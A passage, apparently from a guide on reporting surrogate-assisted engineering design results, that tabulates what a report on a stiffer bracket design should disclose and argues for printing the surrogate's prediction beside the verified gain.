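| The gain over a named baseline, with both designs in the same model | 12% stiffer than the current bracket at equal mass |
| The highest level of evidence for that gain | Finite-element analysis, no physical test |
| The surrogate's prediction for the same design | 18% |
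| How the team chose the design | Best of 60 simulated designs, then simulated again on a new mesh |
| The numerical uncertainty of the gain | ±1 percentage point between meshes |
| All reference evaluations, including training data and failures | 200 for training, 60 in the search, 9 of them failed |
| The result under manufacturing and load variation | Gain of 7 to 13% |
| Effects that the model leaves out | Fatigue and weld quality |
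| Changes to the objective, limits or simulator during the campaign | One minimum thickness added, all designs scored again |

The report should include the surrogate's prediction alongside the result. From a gap between 18 and 12 per cent, the next team can judge how far to trust that surrogate near its chosen designs, which they cannot judge from its accuracy on random designs. If no reference evaluation is possible, as in the *ShapeBench* car task, the report should call the figure a predicted gain in its title and summary as well as in the methods section.
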